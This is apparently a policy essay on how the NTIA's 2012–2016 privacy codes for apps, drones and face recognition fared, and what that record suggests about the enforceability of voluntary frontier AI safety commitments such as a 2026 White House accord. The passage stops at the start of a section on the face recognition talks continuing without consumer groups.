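# What US privacy codes of conduct predict about voluntary commitments by frontier AI companies

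## The privacy codes, the AI commitments and how to compare them

A voluntary commitment is a public promise a company makes about its own conduct when no law requires it. Between 2012 and 2016, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, convened companies and consumer groups to write voluntary privacy rules for mobile apps, face recognition and drones. Since 2023, the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have made voluntary safety promises to governments. The most recent US example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026.

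The privacy talks ended ten years ago, so we can now trace their results. The AI commitments are newer, and most have had little time to succeed or fail. To judge whether the results of the privacy codes can be used to predict those of the AI commitments, we need to know how the codes' designers expected them to work and how much of that design the AI commitments share.

### The 2012 blueprint

The Obama administration set out the design in the White House's *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World* (2012), which it released on February 23 of that year. Most federal privacy statutes covered single sectors, such as health care, education and finance, or the online data of children. Much of the personal data that companies used on the internet fell outside them. The administration's plan for filling the gap had six steps:

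1. The White House states seven general principles, the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. One of them is a right to reasonable limits on the data that companies collect and keep.
2. The NTIA convenes open talks about one market or technology, with companies, privacy advocates, academics and law enforcers in the room. The name for such talks is a multistakeholder process.
3. The participants write a code of conduct that spells out what the principles require in that market.
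4. Each company decides whether to adopt the code publicly.
5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, acts against companies that adopt the code and then break it.
6. Congress writes the principles into law, so that companies without a code have obligations too.

The last step was important because it would have given companies a reason to adopt a code. Under the law that the White House proposed, the FTC would review a code within a fixed time, such as 180 days. A company that followed an approved code would gain a safe harbor, meaning that the FTC would not enforce the statute's general provisions against it. A company that refused the code would be subject to those provisions. This kind of law, which applies if voluntary talks fail or companies break their promises, is called a legislative backstop. A credible threat to pass one can serve the same purpose.

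Congress had not passed the law when the last of the talks ended in June 2016. A coalition was still urging President Obama to advance the bill of rights in February 2014, according to a headline on the *White House* page of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. The administration had decided from the start to hold the talks with or without legislation. Without a law, companies had two reasons to adopt a code. Consumers would trust them more, and the FTC would count adherence in their favor in any enforcement action. Both inducements look weak. Leniency would matter only to a company that expected trouble with the FTC, and adopting a code gives the FTC one more promise to enforce.

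The White House justified trying this approach by arguing that multistakeholder groups can work faster than regulators and treaty bodies. It pointed to the engineers who set the internet's technical standards, who often make significant progress within months, and attributed their success to a shared interest in a common solution. That explanation gives reason to doubt the analogy. Two firms whose equipment cannot connect both lose until they agree on a standard, but a firm that earns money from personal data loses little while privacy talks stall, unless it faces something worse if they fail.

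### The NTIA's part

NTIA's *White House Unveils New Comprehensive Privacy Blueprint* (2012), a short notice published the day of the release, committed the agency to convening the talks at the White House's request. NTIA would help pick topics, open the meetings to anyone interested and help the parties look for compromises, "rather than substituting its own judgment." It could not impose a rule if the talks failed, and the federal government could not revise a finished code.

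In ordinary rulemaking, an agency hears from much the same parties and then writes a rule that binds every company in the field. Under the blueprint, the participants decided what the code said, and each company decided whether to adopt it. The White House considered this a strength because people who know a technology can change a code quickly when the technology changes. It also meant that a company that disliked a draft could decline to adopt it.

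The NTIA ran the process three times. The app talks began in summer 2012 and produced a code of conduct on July 25, 2013. The agency announced talks on face recognition in December 2013 and held the first meeting on February 6, 2014, according to Biometric Update's *NTIA continues meetings to develop data privacy guidelines for facial recognition technology*. Those talks ended on June 15, 2016, a year after consumer groups walked out. The drone talks ran from 2015 to May 2016 and produced agreed recommendations.

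### How a promise becomes a legal duty

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." The FTC's deception authority under this section lets it act against companies that mislead consumers, for example by breaking a public promise. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. By 2012, the FTC and state attorneys general had brought cases against companies that broke their own voluntary privacy policies. The White House expected the same reasoning to cover codes of conduct.

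Suppose a code requires weather apps to list every kind of business that receives a user's location, and a small weather app firm called Drizzle sells locations to advertisers without listing advertisers. If Drizzle has never claimed to follow the code, it has broken no promise about it, and the FTC needs some other ground, such as a false line in Drizzle's privacy policy or the separate power over unfair practices. If Drizzle's website says it follows the code, that statement is false and the FTC can bring a case. Drizzle created the duty to follow the code by making the statement, and it can end that duty, at least for the future, by taking the statement down before it changes its practice.

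Wiley Rein, a law firm that took part in the app talks, gave companies the same account in *NTIA Mobile Apps Privacy Process Moves Forward*. No company had to test or adopt the app code, but if one publicly pledged to follow it, the FTC could enforce that pledge. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise a company against making one.

Enforceability therefore depends largely on whether a text is a code of conduct or a set of best practices. A code of conduct, as the blueprint uses the term, becomes enforceable against a company once the company publicly says it follows the code. Best practices are recommendations, which a company can support without promising to follow them. If Drizzle says only that it welcomes a set of recommendations, its sales of location data do not make that statement false. Drizzle could still turn the recommendations into an enforceable promise by declaring that it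 complies with every line, but it is less likely to do so when the text calls for less.

In December 2013, the NTIA's stated goal for the face recognition talks was a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct." According to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, "a group of stakeholders" instead came to consensus on a best practices document. The plan already lacked its sixth step, the law, and this change greatly weakened the fifth step, enforcement.

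### The AI commitments since 2023

Some voluntary commitments by frontier AI companies are joint statements to governments. Others are policies called frontier safety frameworks, in which a single company says which model capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do when it finds them.

| Date | Commitment | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2023 | White House commitments | Seven companies promised the Biden administration to test models for security risks, protect them from theft and share safety information. |
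| From September 2023 | Company frontier safety frameworks | Anthropic, and then other developers, published their own policies on dangerous capabilities. |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Sixteen companies promised, at an AI summit in South Korea, to publish frameworks of this kind. |
| September 29, 2026 | 2026 accord | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page text on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. |

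No federal law backed any of these commitments when the companies made them. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought the 2023 commitments potentially valuable, but could not tell how forceful they would be without legislation, or whether they would help or block regulation. Griffin (2023), who ran public policy at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was more critical in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*. Griffin saw no penalties and no watchdog, called the result a "handshake agreement" and thought the companies highly likely to break it. Griffin also objected that academics and civil society had almost no part in shaping the text. The NTIA did better on that point, at least at first, because it opened its meetings to everyone.

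The 2026 accord is even weaker on enforcement. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump, who opposes federal AI legislation, called the accord "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, as agencies that could deal with bad actors. The accord may still have a faint legislative backstop, since Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, noted its vague reference to future "laws or regulations."

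In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but said that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Two of the signers, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called the accord a start.

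The FTC keeps its deception authority even though it is not on the president's list. It is harder to say whether signing the accord amounts to a promise of the kind Drizzle made. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the text urges frontier developers to adopt four sets of practices, so signing it is closer to supporting best practices than to adopting a code. A company's own safety framework looks more like an adopted code because it sets out what that company will do. Even then, deception law protects consumers, and it is uncertain whether a promise to test a model for help with biological weapons affects anyone's choice of chatbot.

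### What it means for a promise to constrain a company

A company can comply fully with a code or commitment it has signed and be no more constrained than before. Three tests distinguish promises that constrain a company from those that only describe what it already does.

The difference test is whether a company acts differently than it would have without the promise. Compliance alone can't show this. The six signers of the 2026 accord had already adopted several of its practices, as Deutscher pointed out, so following those practices fully would not show whether the accord had any effect. This test is the hardest to apply because nobody can observe the same company without the promise. Researchers can only compare the company's conduct with what it did earlier or with what similar companies that did not sign are doing.

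The cost test is whether a company keeps its promise when doing so hurts its business, for example by delaying a product while a rival releases one. Most promises are easy to keep on most days, so a long record of compliance on those days is poor evidence of whether the company will comply when it is hard.

The consequence test is whether breaking the promise has a consequence for the company that managers can foresee and weigh before they decide. A fine or a court order would count, and so would lost customers, the departure of key staff or a new law.

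A promise can pass one test and fail another. Drizzle might stop selling locations because of the code, start again when an advertiser triples its offer, and then pay a fine. Another company might keep an expensive promise out of conviction, even though it would face no penalty for breaking it. Voluntary texts can also be useful without constraining companies. The White House expected its principles to serve as a template for privacy protection even if Congress never acted, and a common vocabulary for companies and legislators has some value. But these uses don't replace constraint where the public is relying on a company to hold back.

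### What three past cases can predict

Three cases are too few to establish a failure rate. Even if all three privacy texts had failed outright and the AI commitments came from the same pool of promises, most promises in that pool could still succeed. With a true failure rate of only 37 percent, three failures in a row would occur about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). The actual evidence is weaker still because the cases were not independent. One agency convened all three sets of talks, under one administration and with the same law missing, so a flaw in one was likely to appear in the others. The AI commitments also clearly come from a different pool.

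A few well-documented cases can reveal a mechanism. If companies refused strict terms when no law threatened them, that suggests an incentive, and one can check whether AI companies face the same incentive now. The AI commitments are likely to have the same weakness where they share a feature that weakened the privacy codes, but the privacy record gives little guidance where they don't. The differences can favor either side. The app code had a designated enforcer, which the 2026 accord lacks, but frontier AI companies work under far more public scrutiny than the maker of a weather app did in 2013.

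Several kinds of evidence bear on the comparison, and they suit different tests. Records of the negotiations show what companies would accept, but not what they did afterwards. Experiments with privacy notices and seals show whether a promise gave users accurate information, even if the company kept it. Bargaining theory suggests why a company would accept or refuse a strict code. For AI, a close reading of the texts shows how much the companies promised. Outside researchers have also graded AI companies' conduct against those promises, mostly from public evidence, but their scores rarely include the comparison that the difference test needs. Episodes in which a commitment came to conflict with a company's interests bear directly on the cost test, and the actions of agencies and courts bear directly on the consequence test. Other industries provide more cases, but they resemble AI less closely.

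## The app and drone privacy talks, which ended in agreed texts

The NTIA's talks on mobile apps and on drones each ended in a text that many participants supported. The agency posted agendas, drafts and participants' statements from both, so we can compare them to see which demands companies accepted and which they resisted. But the public record has large gaps, and only 19 of the app code's 142 earlier versions became public, according to Carson's *With U.S. Politically Divided, Multi-Stakeholder Processes Are the Future*. Comparing two public drafts can therefore show that a clause changed, but not who asked for the change or what they gave up to get it.

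### How the app talks narrowed to a short notice

Participants in the app talks met 16 times between July 12, 2012, and July 25, 2013, by NTIA's count. NTIA chose to start with transparency, one of the White House's seven privacy principles. Lawrence Strickling, who headed the agency, called the subject "discrete enough to be addressed in a reasonable period of time," according to Consumer Watchdog's *NTIA Process Yields Privacy Code Seen As Unfinished Product*. Next TV's *Privacy Stakeholders Air Public Differences* reported that some participants feared from the first meeting that the talks would produce rules about notice and never address whether apps should be free to do what the notices described.

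Consumer groups threatened to walk out of the second meeting because they wanted industry briefings on how apps worked before discussing substance. The NTIA agreed to the briefings, according to Next TV's *Consumer Groups to Get Industry Briefings on Mobile Apps*, and participants scheduled four for September. Venable, a law firm whose partner Stu Ingis represented the Direct Marketing Association, organized two of them.

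Venable also wrote the first draft of the code, which participants rejected in October (Law360, *Stakeholders Reject First Shot At Mobile App Privacy Code*). In November they agreed that the code needed a short-form notice, a brief summary in standard terms that users could read on a phone (Law360, *Stakeholders Debate Timetable For Mobile App Privacy Code*). In December the law firm Winston & Strawn (2012) described a draft that still recommended a comprehensive notice as well as a short one.

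By then, a different group had put forward sample screens for a short notice. Its members were the Application Developers Alliance, a trade group, and three advocacy organizations: the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Consumer Action and the World Privacy Forum. All four were in the core group that drafted the code, along with the Future of Privacy Forum (a think tank), the software company Intuit, the privacy certification company TRUSTe and a lawyer from the firm DLA Piper. By June 2013, people from the developers' alliance and the World Privacy Forum were presenting the redrafts, according to NTIA's *Agenda* (2013) for that month's meeting.

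Advocates therefore accepted the narrow scope without companies forcing it on them. Three of the four organizations behind the sample screens existed to defend consumers or civil liberties, and they focused on a notice because they had some chance of getting one. But the talks dropped limits on what apps could collect, a major protection that the White House had listed among its principles. The final preamble only encourages developers to follow the other "Fair Information Practices," traditional privacy principles that include such limits.

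### What an app had to disclose

NTIA's *Short Form Notice Code of Conduct to Promote Transparency* (July 25, 2013 text) required companies that adopted it to tell users about eight kinds of data and eight kinds of recipients.

| Data the app collects | Outsiders with whom the app shares user data |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as fingerprints | Ad networks |
| Browser history | Phone carriers |
| Phone or text log | Consumer data resellers |
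| Contacts | Data analytics providers |
| Financial information | Government entities |
| Health, medical or therapy information | Operating systems and platforms |
| Precise location | Other apps |
| User files, such as photos and calendars | Social networks |

The notice had to use words, with icons optional, and give users ready access to an explanation of each term. It also had to name the company behind the app and give users a way to reach the full privacy policy, if there was one. The code encouraged, but did not require, companies to show the notice before a user installed the app.

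If Drizzle, the weather app firm, had adopted this code, it would have had to state in its notice that it collected precise location and shared it with ad networks, but it could have kept selling every user's location. The code did not limit the collection or sale of data, so a company could comply fully by changing only what it told people.

The code also contained a long list of exemptions. A company did not have to disclose:

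- data that never left the phone;
- data from which it had promptly removed identifying details, if it took reasonable steps to prevent anyone from restoring them;
- collection or sharing necessary for seven operational purposes, including security, legal compliance and work to "maintain, improve or analyze the functioning of the app";
- sharing with a service provider whose contract confined it to serving the app and barred it from passing the data on;
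- details that a user typed into an open field without encouragement;
- financial data in an app that sold things, until the user bought something, unless the app also gathered such data passively;
- collection or sharing that the company had neither authorized nor known about.

Most of these exceptions are reasonable on their own. Users don't need to be told that a login page checks passwords, for example. But "improve or analyze" is broad enough to cover a lot of routine tracking inside an app, and the company would have been the first to judge what was necessary.

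### How the duties changed between May and July 2013

The May 16 draft, NTIA's *Code of Conduct on Mobile App Transparency* (2013), is stricter than the July text in some ways and weaker in others.

The July text strengthened the duty to disclose sharing with the government. Under the May draft, an app could leave out any sharing that the law required "or expressly permitted." The July text kept the exception for required sharing but limited the exception for permitted sharing to sharing "expressly permitted in an emergency." If a statute allowed Drizzle to hand location records to the police but didn't compel it to, Drizzle could have done so without telling users under the May draft, but would have had to tell them under the July text unless there was an emergency.

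App makers' duty to know what their own apps were doing became weaker between the May draft and the July text. App makers often build in software from advertising or analytics firms that can send out data on its own. The May draft made no allowance for an app maker's ignorance of this. The July text excused a company that had not authorized the sharing, did not know of it and had not deliberately avoided finding out. Once the company learned of the sharing, it had to stop it or correct the notice promptly. These conditions rule out the worst abuse, but they don't require a company to check, and outsiders can't easily tell deliberate avoidance from neglect.

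Another change was whether an app had to list categories that did not apply to it. In May, an app had to list only the data it collected and the recipients it used. In July, it had to list all 16 categories and distinguish those that applied from those that didn't, so that users could compare apps. A company could still use the shorter list if it ran user tests in good faith and found that it worked significantly better. *What's Next for the NTIA Mobile App Transparency Code?*, by TrustArc (formerly TRUSTe), compared this to choosing between a nutrition label, which has a fixed set of rows, and an ingredients list.

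For some clauses, we know who wanted what. Three trade associations (the Direct Marketing Association, the Entertainment Software Association and NetChoice) marked up the May draft, and the agency posted their version, also titled NTIA's *Code of Conduct on Mobile App Transparency* (2013). The associations wanted apps to disclose only data that the apps "affirmatively" shared and that carried a unique identifier. They also asked for exemptions for personalized content and for contextual advertising (ads chosen to match what is on the screen). The July text contains neither exemption and does not limit disclosure to data with unique identifiers. The word "affirmatively" reappears in the new clause on sharing that a company "does not affirmatively authorize." That looks like a partial concession to the trade associations, though no public draft identifies who proposed the clause.

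Companies lost several points in the last ten weeks, so on this evidence they did not simply weaken the code until they liked it. But every point they lost concerned disclosure. By then, nobody was proposing that the code restrict what apps did with data.

### The vote of July 25, 2013

At the final meeting, the NTIA asked participants to choose among four positions. Consumer Watchdog's *Effort To Craft Apps "Transparency Code" Shows Futility of Multi-Stakeholder Process* quoted the agency's definitions of these positions and reported the result.

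| Position | What it committed the participant to | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse | An intention to adopt the code after developing and testing a notice | 2 |
| Support | Nothing, either for the participant or for its members | 20 |
| Further consideration | Nothing | 17 |
| Object | Nothing | 1 |

Only 2 of the 40 voters, or 5 percent, said they intended to adopt the code. Endorsements and support together came to 22, a slim majority that excludes abstentions. These numbers are also not fully reliable because, as the Consumer Federation of America complained, several people from one company or organization could each vote.

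Participants disagreed about what the vote had settled. The Application Developers Alliance announced an agreement that the notices were ready for testing. Ingis, the Direct Marketing Association's lawyer, said there was no consensus and the code was not done. Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, abstained and said the NTIA "should be nominated to run elections for the Kremlin," according to Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Vote Sends Mixed Signals*. The NTIA's Strickling called the outcome a "seminal milestone."

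NTIA recorded that the group had agreed to stop drafting the code and begin reviewing, testing and implementing it. Several participants called this "freezing" the text, which meant keeping the wording fixed for the time being so that companies could test notices on real users. Agreeing to the freeze did not commit any company to adopt the code.

Postponing the tests also gave companies a respectable reason to wait. A subcommittee worked on user tests for part of the year but ran none because its members could not agree on a method, Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America told Next TV (*CFA Abstains From Voting on Mobile App Privacy Code*). Academic researchers separately tested whether people understood the code's categories. Industry statements that week were supportive but carefully worded. CTIA, the wireless carriers' association, supported "company consideration" of the code,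 according to Next TV's *NTIA Issues Draft Mobile App Code of Conduct*. The Internet Commerce Coalition supported the code and encouraged companies to test notices. Verizon's *How the NTIA convened a multi-stakeholder group* called the process a success but did not say that Verizon would adopt the code.

### Why consumer groups disagreed about the code

Advocates who had attended the same meetings came to opposite conclusions. World Privacy Forum's *WPF supports NTIA Short Form Notice Code of Conduct to Promote Transparency* (2013) described the code as an "incremental and positive step forward" and as the first of its kind that consumer groups had meaningfully helped to write. The group supported the code because users would have a notice that stayed available inside the app, the definitions improved on those in existing self-regulatory programs, and the notices could teach people what apps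 do with data.

The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA on the NTIA Short Form Notice Code of Conduct* (2013) called both the code and the process "seriously flawed." The federation's main objection was that the code covered sharing with third parties, and a company under the same ownership did not count as one. If Drizzle's parent company also owned an ad network, Drizzle could send it every user's location and still tell users that it shared nothing with ad networks. This defect is serious because a notice saying that an app does not share data with advertisers gives users a reason to relax, when without any notice they might have stayed wary.

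The federation also complained that the notice did not explain how companies would use the data, and the code's two lists do not explain this. The drafters did explain each of the 16 categories, so the federation's claim that the code lacked any definitions is overstated. But they did not define "third party", and the objection about sister companies depends on what that term means.

Much of the disagreement came from what each group compared the code with. The World Privacy Forum compared it with earlier self-regulation, much of which industry had written alone. The federation compared it with what users needed to know and with the privacy law that the administration had promised. It worried that US trade negotiators would present the talks to Europe as proof that the country could do without such a law. It thought talks of this kind might make sense for working out how to apply a baseline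 privacy statute, but it wanted the statute first.

Two of the benefits that the World Privacy Forum attributed to the code, notice in the app and user education, also depended on companies adopting it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, said the code gave the FTC "substantial grounds for enforcement," but this too depended on adoption.

### The drone talks began with a weaker aim

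President Obama ordered the drone talks in a memorandum of February 15, 2015, on the use of unmanned aircraft systems (UAS), the official term for drones. The memorandum called for a process to "develop and communicate best practices" for privacy, accountability and transparency, according to NTIA's *Multistakeholder Process*. The app talks had aimed for an enforceable code of conduct. Because the president had asked only for recommendations on drones, the form of the drone text does not show that companies bargained a code down to recommendations.

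The participants in the drone talks met six times between August 3, 2015, and May 18, 2016. The Center for Democracy and Technology circulated a template in September. The law firm Hogan Lovells marked up the center's draft in October and wrote its own in November, and by late December the participants had a combined draft. The version presented at the last meeting carried the names of ten organizations, including Amazon, the Consumer Technology Association, and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

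The final text, NTIA's *Voluntary Best Practices for UAS Privacy, Transparency, and Accountability*, contains five recommendations to people and companies that fly drones:

1. Inform others that you are using a drone and may collect data about them.
2. Show care when you fly, and when you collect and store data that identifies people.
3. Limit how you use and share that data.
4. Secure it.
5. Monitor and comply with drone laws as they change.

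The drone best practices go further than the app code in covering conduct as well as disclosure. Under them, an operator should not use drone data about an identifiable person to decide on a job, credit or health care treatment without that person's consent, except for health care uses that sector rules permit. This restriction became firmer in the last weeks of the talks. The April 22 draft, NTIA's *Voluntary Best Practices for UAS Privacy, Transparency, and Accountability* (2016), would also have let operators use data collected under a contract for these purposes, but the final text dropped that exception.

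Most of the other recommendations are much softer. An operator "should make a reasonable effort" to tell people in advance the general time and area in which a drone may intentionally collect data about them, but only "where practicable." An operator that gives no notice therefore has at least three defenses: notice was not practicable, it made a reasonable effort, or the drone filmed people only by accident. The text defines both "where practicable" and "reasonable" as depending largely on the operator's circumstances. Similar phrases qualify the advice on flying over private property, keeping data and using data for marketing.

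The Future of Privacy Forum's *Multi-Stakeholder Group Finalizes Agreement on Best Practices for Drone Use* (2016) defended the qualifiers, saying they gave flexibility to hobbyists, to small operators and in situations where compliance would be impractical. The argument has some force, since the same document had to suit a teenager with a camera drone and Amazon's delivery fleet. But the drafters could have written firmer duties for large commercial operators and softer ones for hobbyists. They did add a separate page of guidelines for recreational fliers, but they kept the qualifiers in the main text.

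### Disclaimers, exemptions and signatures

The drone text opens with a statement that it does not create a "legal standard of care," the level of caution courts use to judge whether someone was negligent. The drafters added that they did not intend the text as a template for statutes or regulations, partly because mandatory rules on gathering images could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

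A disclaimer cannot bind a court or a legislature. The law firm Wiley Rein told clients in *NTIA Concludes UAS Multistakeholder Process; Releases Consensus Document on Voluntary Best Practices* that the practices could still become the basis for regulation or a de facto industry standard. It also repeated its warning from the app talks about public pledges. The disclaimer is better evidence that the supporters wanted a text with as few legal consequences as possible.

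News organizations secured the clearest exemption. According to the News Media Alliance's *NTIA "Best Practices" on UAS Privacy*, a coalition of them insisted throughout that the practices must not restrict reporting or photography of public spaces. In the April draft, the practices were "not designed to apply" to newsgatherers. In the final text, they "do not apply," and a new sentence confirms that news organizations may use drones in public spaces as they would any comparable technology.

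NTIA lists 21 supporters of the final text. Five are associations or coalitions of news organizations and publishers, so part of the apparent consensus came from groups whose newsgathering members had little to comply with. Another eight are trade associations for technology, drones or business in general, and four are advocacy groups or think tanks. Only four are individual companies: Amazon, Intel, PrecisionHawk (a drone company) and X, the research arm of Google's parent company.

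Three digital rights or civil liberties groups, the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Access Now, sent a joint letter on the draft to the last meeting, and none of them is listed as a supporter. The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had supported the app code, a modest voluntary text, three years earlier, which makes their refusal harder to attribute to hostility to voluntary rules in general. The drone makers DJI and Yuneec, which joined a separate statement with hobbyists' groups, are not listed as supporters either.

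### Which companies said they followed the texts

Agreeing on a text was an achievement in itself. In *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, Tene and Hughes (2014) studied a parallel effort to agree on Do Not Track, a browser signal that let users ask websites not to follow them around the web. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, hosted those talks, and after more than two years its group had not settled what "tracking" meant. The NTIA's participants finished the app code in about a year and the drone practices in less than ten months of meetings. But Tene and Hughes also warned that industry might barely adopt such a text even if negotiators finished it.

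The best public evidence on adoption of the app code is NTIA's *Statement from Assistant Secretary Strickling on Enhanced Privacy Notices* (2014), a press release issued a year after the vote. Strickling said that the Application Developers Alliance, Intuit and TRUSTe had released notices "based on" the code, and that Lookout, a mobile security company, and ACT, another association of app developers, had tested and implemented notices.

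Two of the five are trade associations, which cannot commit their members, and TRUSTe's business was certifying other companies' privacy practices. The other two, Intuit and Lookout, had consumer apps of their own. Intuit had announced in February 2013 that it planned to adopt the code, according to NTIA. Lookout designed a short notice for its own use and then gave the design away, according to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. Both companies released free templates for other developers in early 2014.

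The count is five organizations on a generous reading and two app companies on a strict one. Even two may be too high for enforcement purposes, because a notice "based on" a code can depart from it, and Strickling did not quote any company in his statement as promising to follow the code in full. TRUSTe had said in 2013 that it was working on tests with AT&T, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Verizon, but the NTIA's announcement names none of them.

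This count covers only announcements, and companies that made none may have behaved differently from one another. Some probably ignored the code. Others may have improved their notices without mentioning it, to avoid making an enforceable promise. A small developer might have copied a template without issuing a press release. A missing announcement is therefore weak evidence about whether the code changed what users saw. It is better evidence about enforcement, which depended on a public claim, although a company could have made that claim in its app or privacy policy without a press release.

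Law firms gave companies different but compatible advice about the code. Wiley Rein had stressed the risk of making a public pledge. Day Pitney's *NTIA Code of Conduct for Mobile App Notices* (2014) recommended that developers look closely at the new templates, arguing that a clear notice would make them less likely targets for the FTC, state attorneys general and private lawsuits. An accurate notice lowers a company's legal risk whether or not the company mentions the code, so a cautious company could use the template without making the pledge.

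In *Finding Common Ground on UAS* (2016), the NTIA promised to help promote the drone privacy practices to businesses that had not taken part in the talks. Its list of supporters dates from the end of the talks and does not track what they did next. The four companies on the list welcomed the text in 2016, but the number that later pledged to follow it is unknown. If one of them did, the FTC would still have to show that the company had failed to make a "reasonable effort" in circumstances where it was "practicable" to make one.

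## The face recognition talks, which consumer groups left

The face recognition talks also produced a text, but consumer groups rejected it, while trade associations praised it. Of the three sets of talks, these left the clearest record of a refusal, because the consumer groups published their account of how industry turned down their central demand and then a narrower version of it.

### Participants disagreed about consent from the start

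A face recognition system measures a face in an image, turns the measurements into a template and compares that template with stored ones. It can confirm that people are who they claim to be, as when someone unlocks a phone, or it can search a database to identify a stranger. The second use worried consumer groups more, because the system can do it from a distance without the person knowing.

In December 2013, the NTIA set out to get an enforceable code. At the first meeting, in February 2014, Assistant Secretary Strickling said he hoped companies would adopt it (*Remarks of Assistant Secretary Strickling at Multistakeholder Meeting on Commercial Facial Recognition*, 2014). But he also told participants "We are not regulators," so any limit on face recognition would have to be one that companies accepted.

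NTIA's *Proposed Principles that Might be Incorporated into a Code of Conduct* (2014) lists the principles that participants had submitted by May, along with who proposed each one. The ACLU wanted companies to get informed, written and specific consent before storing anyone's faceprint, and again before selling or sharing it. TechFreedom, a think tank, would have let businesses use face recognition on their own property as long as they made consumers aware of it. NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, didn't want the code to prevent anything that companies could do by other methods. The Interactive Advertising Bureau wanted participants to concentrate on uses where they found actual harm. Nobody submitted a principle on limiting collection, although the White House had included one among its own seven principles.

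Participants also disagreed about how binding the code should sound. In NTIA's *Proposed Stakeholder-Drafted Text* (November 2014), the ACLU wrote that a company "must" describe its policies, and IBIA, the biometrics industry's trade association, suggested "should." The ACLU wanted companies to keep face data "securely," but three other trade associations proposed softer wording, such as "commercially reasonable measures."

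IBIA had already alarmed consumer groups in June with a draft stating that anonymity "is forfeited if one chooses to live in society," according to Eggerton's *CDD, ACLU Troubled By Facial Recognition Guidelines*. The version IBIA (2014) issued in August omits that line.

NTIA lists ten meetings and a conference call in 2014. Eggerton's *NTIA Stakeholders Face Facial Recognition Decisions* reports that the last meeting, in December, left two questions open. One was whether to exempt fraud and theft prevention from the code. The other was whether companies could otherwise recognize people by default (opt-out) or only with their permission (opt-in).

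### The narrow rule that industry would not accept

Participants returned to both questions on June 11, 2015, after a six-month gap. NTIA's posted agenda allotted less than two hours in total to security uses, consent and the treatment of minors. It also included setting dates for meetings in July, September, October and November, so the agency did not expect to finish that day.

The consumer groups proposed a general opt-in rule with exceptions. When industry participants refused, the groups offered a narrower rule, which industry also refused. Alvaro Bedoya, who ran the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, gave this account to the trade publication Broadcasting & Cable for *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks*.

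On June 16, nine advocates, including representatives of the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Consumer Federation of America, announced that they were leaving the talks. In a joint statement that EFF posted, they said they were all of the privacy advocates who had taken part in the full process. They said industry had been unable to agree on "any concrete scenario" in which companies should use face recognition only with a consumer's permission.

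The consumer groups' "base minimum" was that a company people had never heard of should not, without their permission, use face recognition to track them on a public street and identify them by name. This left open how a shop could use the technology on its regular customers, how a social network could use it on its users' photos, and how an employer could use it to control access to a building.

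The advocates argued that companies should have found consent acceptable because consumers expected it, some companies already asked for it, and some state laws required it. Bedoya worried that a code written under federal auspices could undermine the consent laws in Illinois and Texas, according to *Consumer Groups Back Out of Federal Talks on Face Recognition*, a news report that Consumer Watchdog reprinted.

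NTIA posted no minutes of the June 11 session, so the details of the refusal come from the people who walked out. Industry's replies are consistent with their account. Carl Szabo of NetChoice said that consensus was still possible on transparency, notice, data security and control over sharing, but he did not mention consent to being identified.

### Industry's reasons

Szabo, whose association counted Google and Facebook among its members, gave the most specific public reasons. In Politico's *Facial recognition talks in turmoil as privacy groups bail*, Szabo said that consumers should have a chance to control the collection and sharing of their face data, but that getting consent in advance each time would be onerous. In July, Szabo gave the example of people needing written consent from friends and family before tagging them in personal albums, according to Eggerton's *NetChoice Praises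 NTIA Facial Recognition Effort*. IBIA had argued in 2014 that entering an office building amounts to opting in, and that "anything else is impractical." It also argued that an opt-in rule would be useless to shops worried about shoplifting because thieves would not opt in.

These are real problems for a general rule, especially one as strict as the ACLU's, but they are not reasons to reject the narrow one. The narrow rule covers unknown companies that identify strangers by name on a public street, so it would not affect tagging friends, admitting staff to a building or a shop watching its own shelves for thieves. Companies may have feared that a code requiring consent on the street would lead to demands for consent at shop entrances. That would explain why companies with no plans to identify strangers still refused, but no industry representative is on record as giving this reason.

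Some companies already followed a stricter rule than the one their representatives would accept. Google and Microsoft had opt-in policies for face recognition, while Facebook required users to opt out, according to DW's *Tech industry wants your face, but not your permission* (2015). Microsoft told DW that it would support an industry-wide opt-in standard only if there was a consensus, but Microsoft was at the talks, so a consensus required its own support. Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy said in Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Advocates Quit Talks Over Industry Use of 'Faceprints'* that Microsoft had in fact opposed setting any standard.

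In a 2015 Slate article, summarized in The Register's *In your face, US citizens! Govt can't save you from corporate eyes* (2015), Bedoya blamed the industry representatives, arguing that most of them worked for trade associations. An association has no product or brand to lose if consumers get angry, so its lobbyists can refuse terms that some of its members already follow. This may well explain part of the refusal, but not all of it, because Bedoya also reported that the representatives of Facebook and Microsoft rejected the proposal.

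### The talks continued without consumer groups

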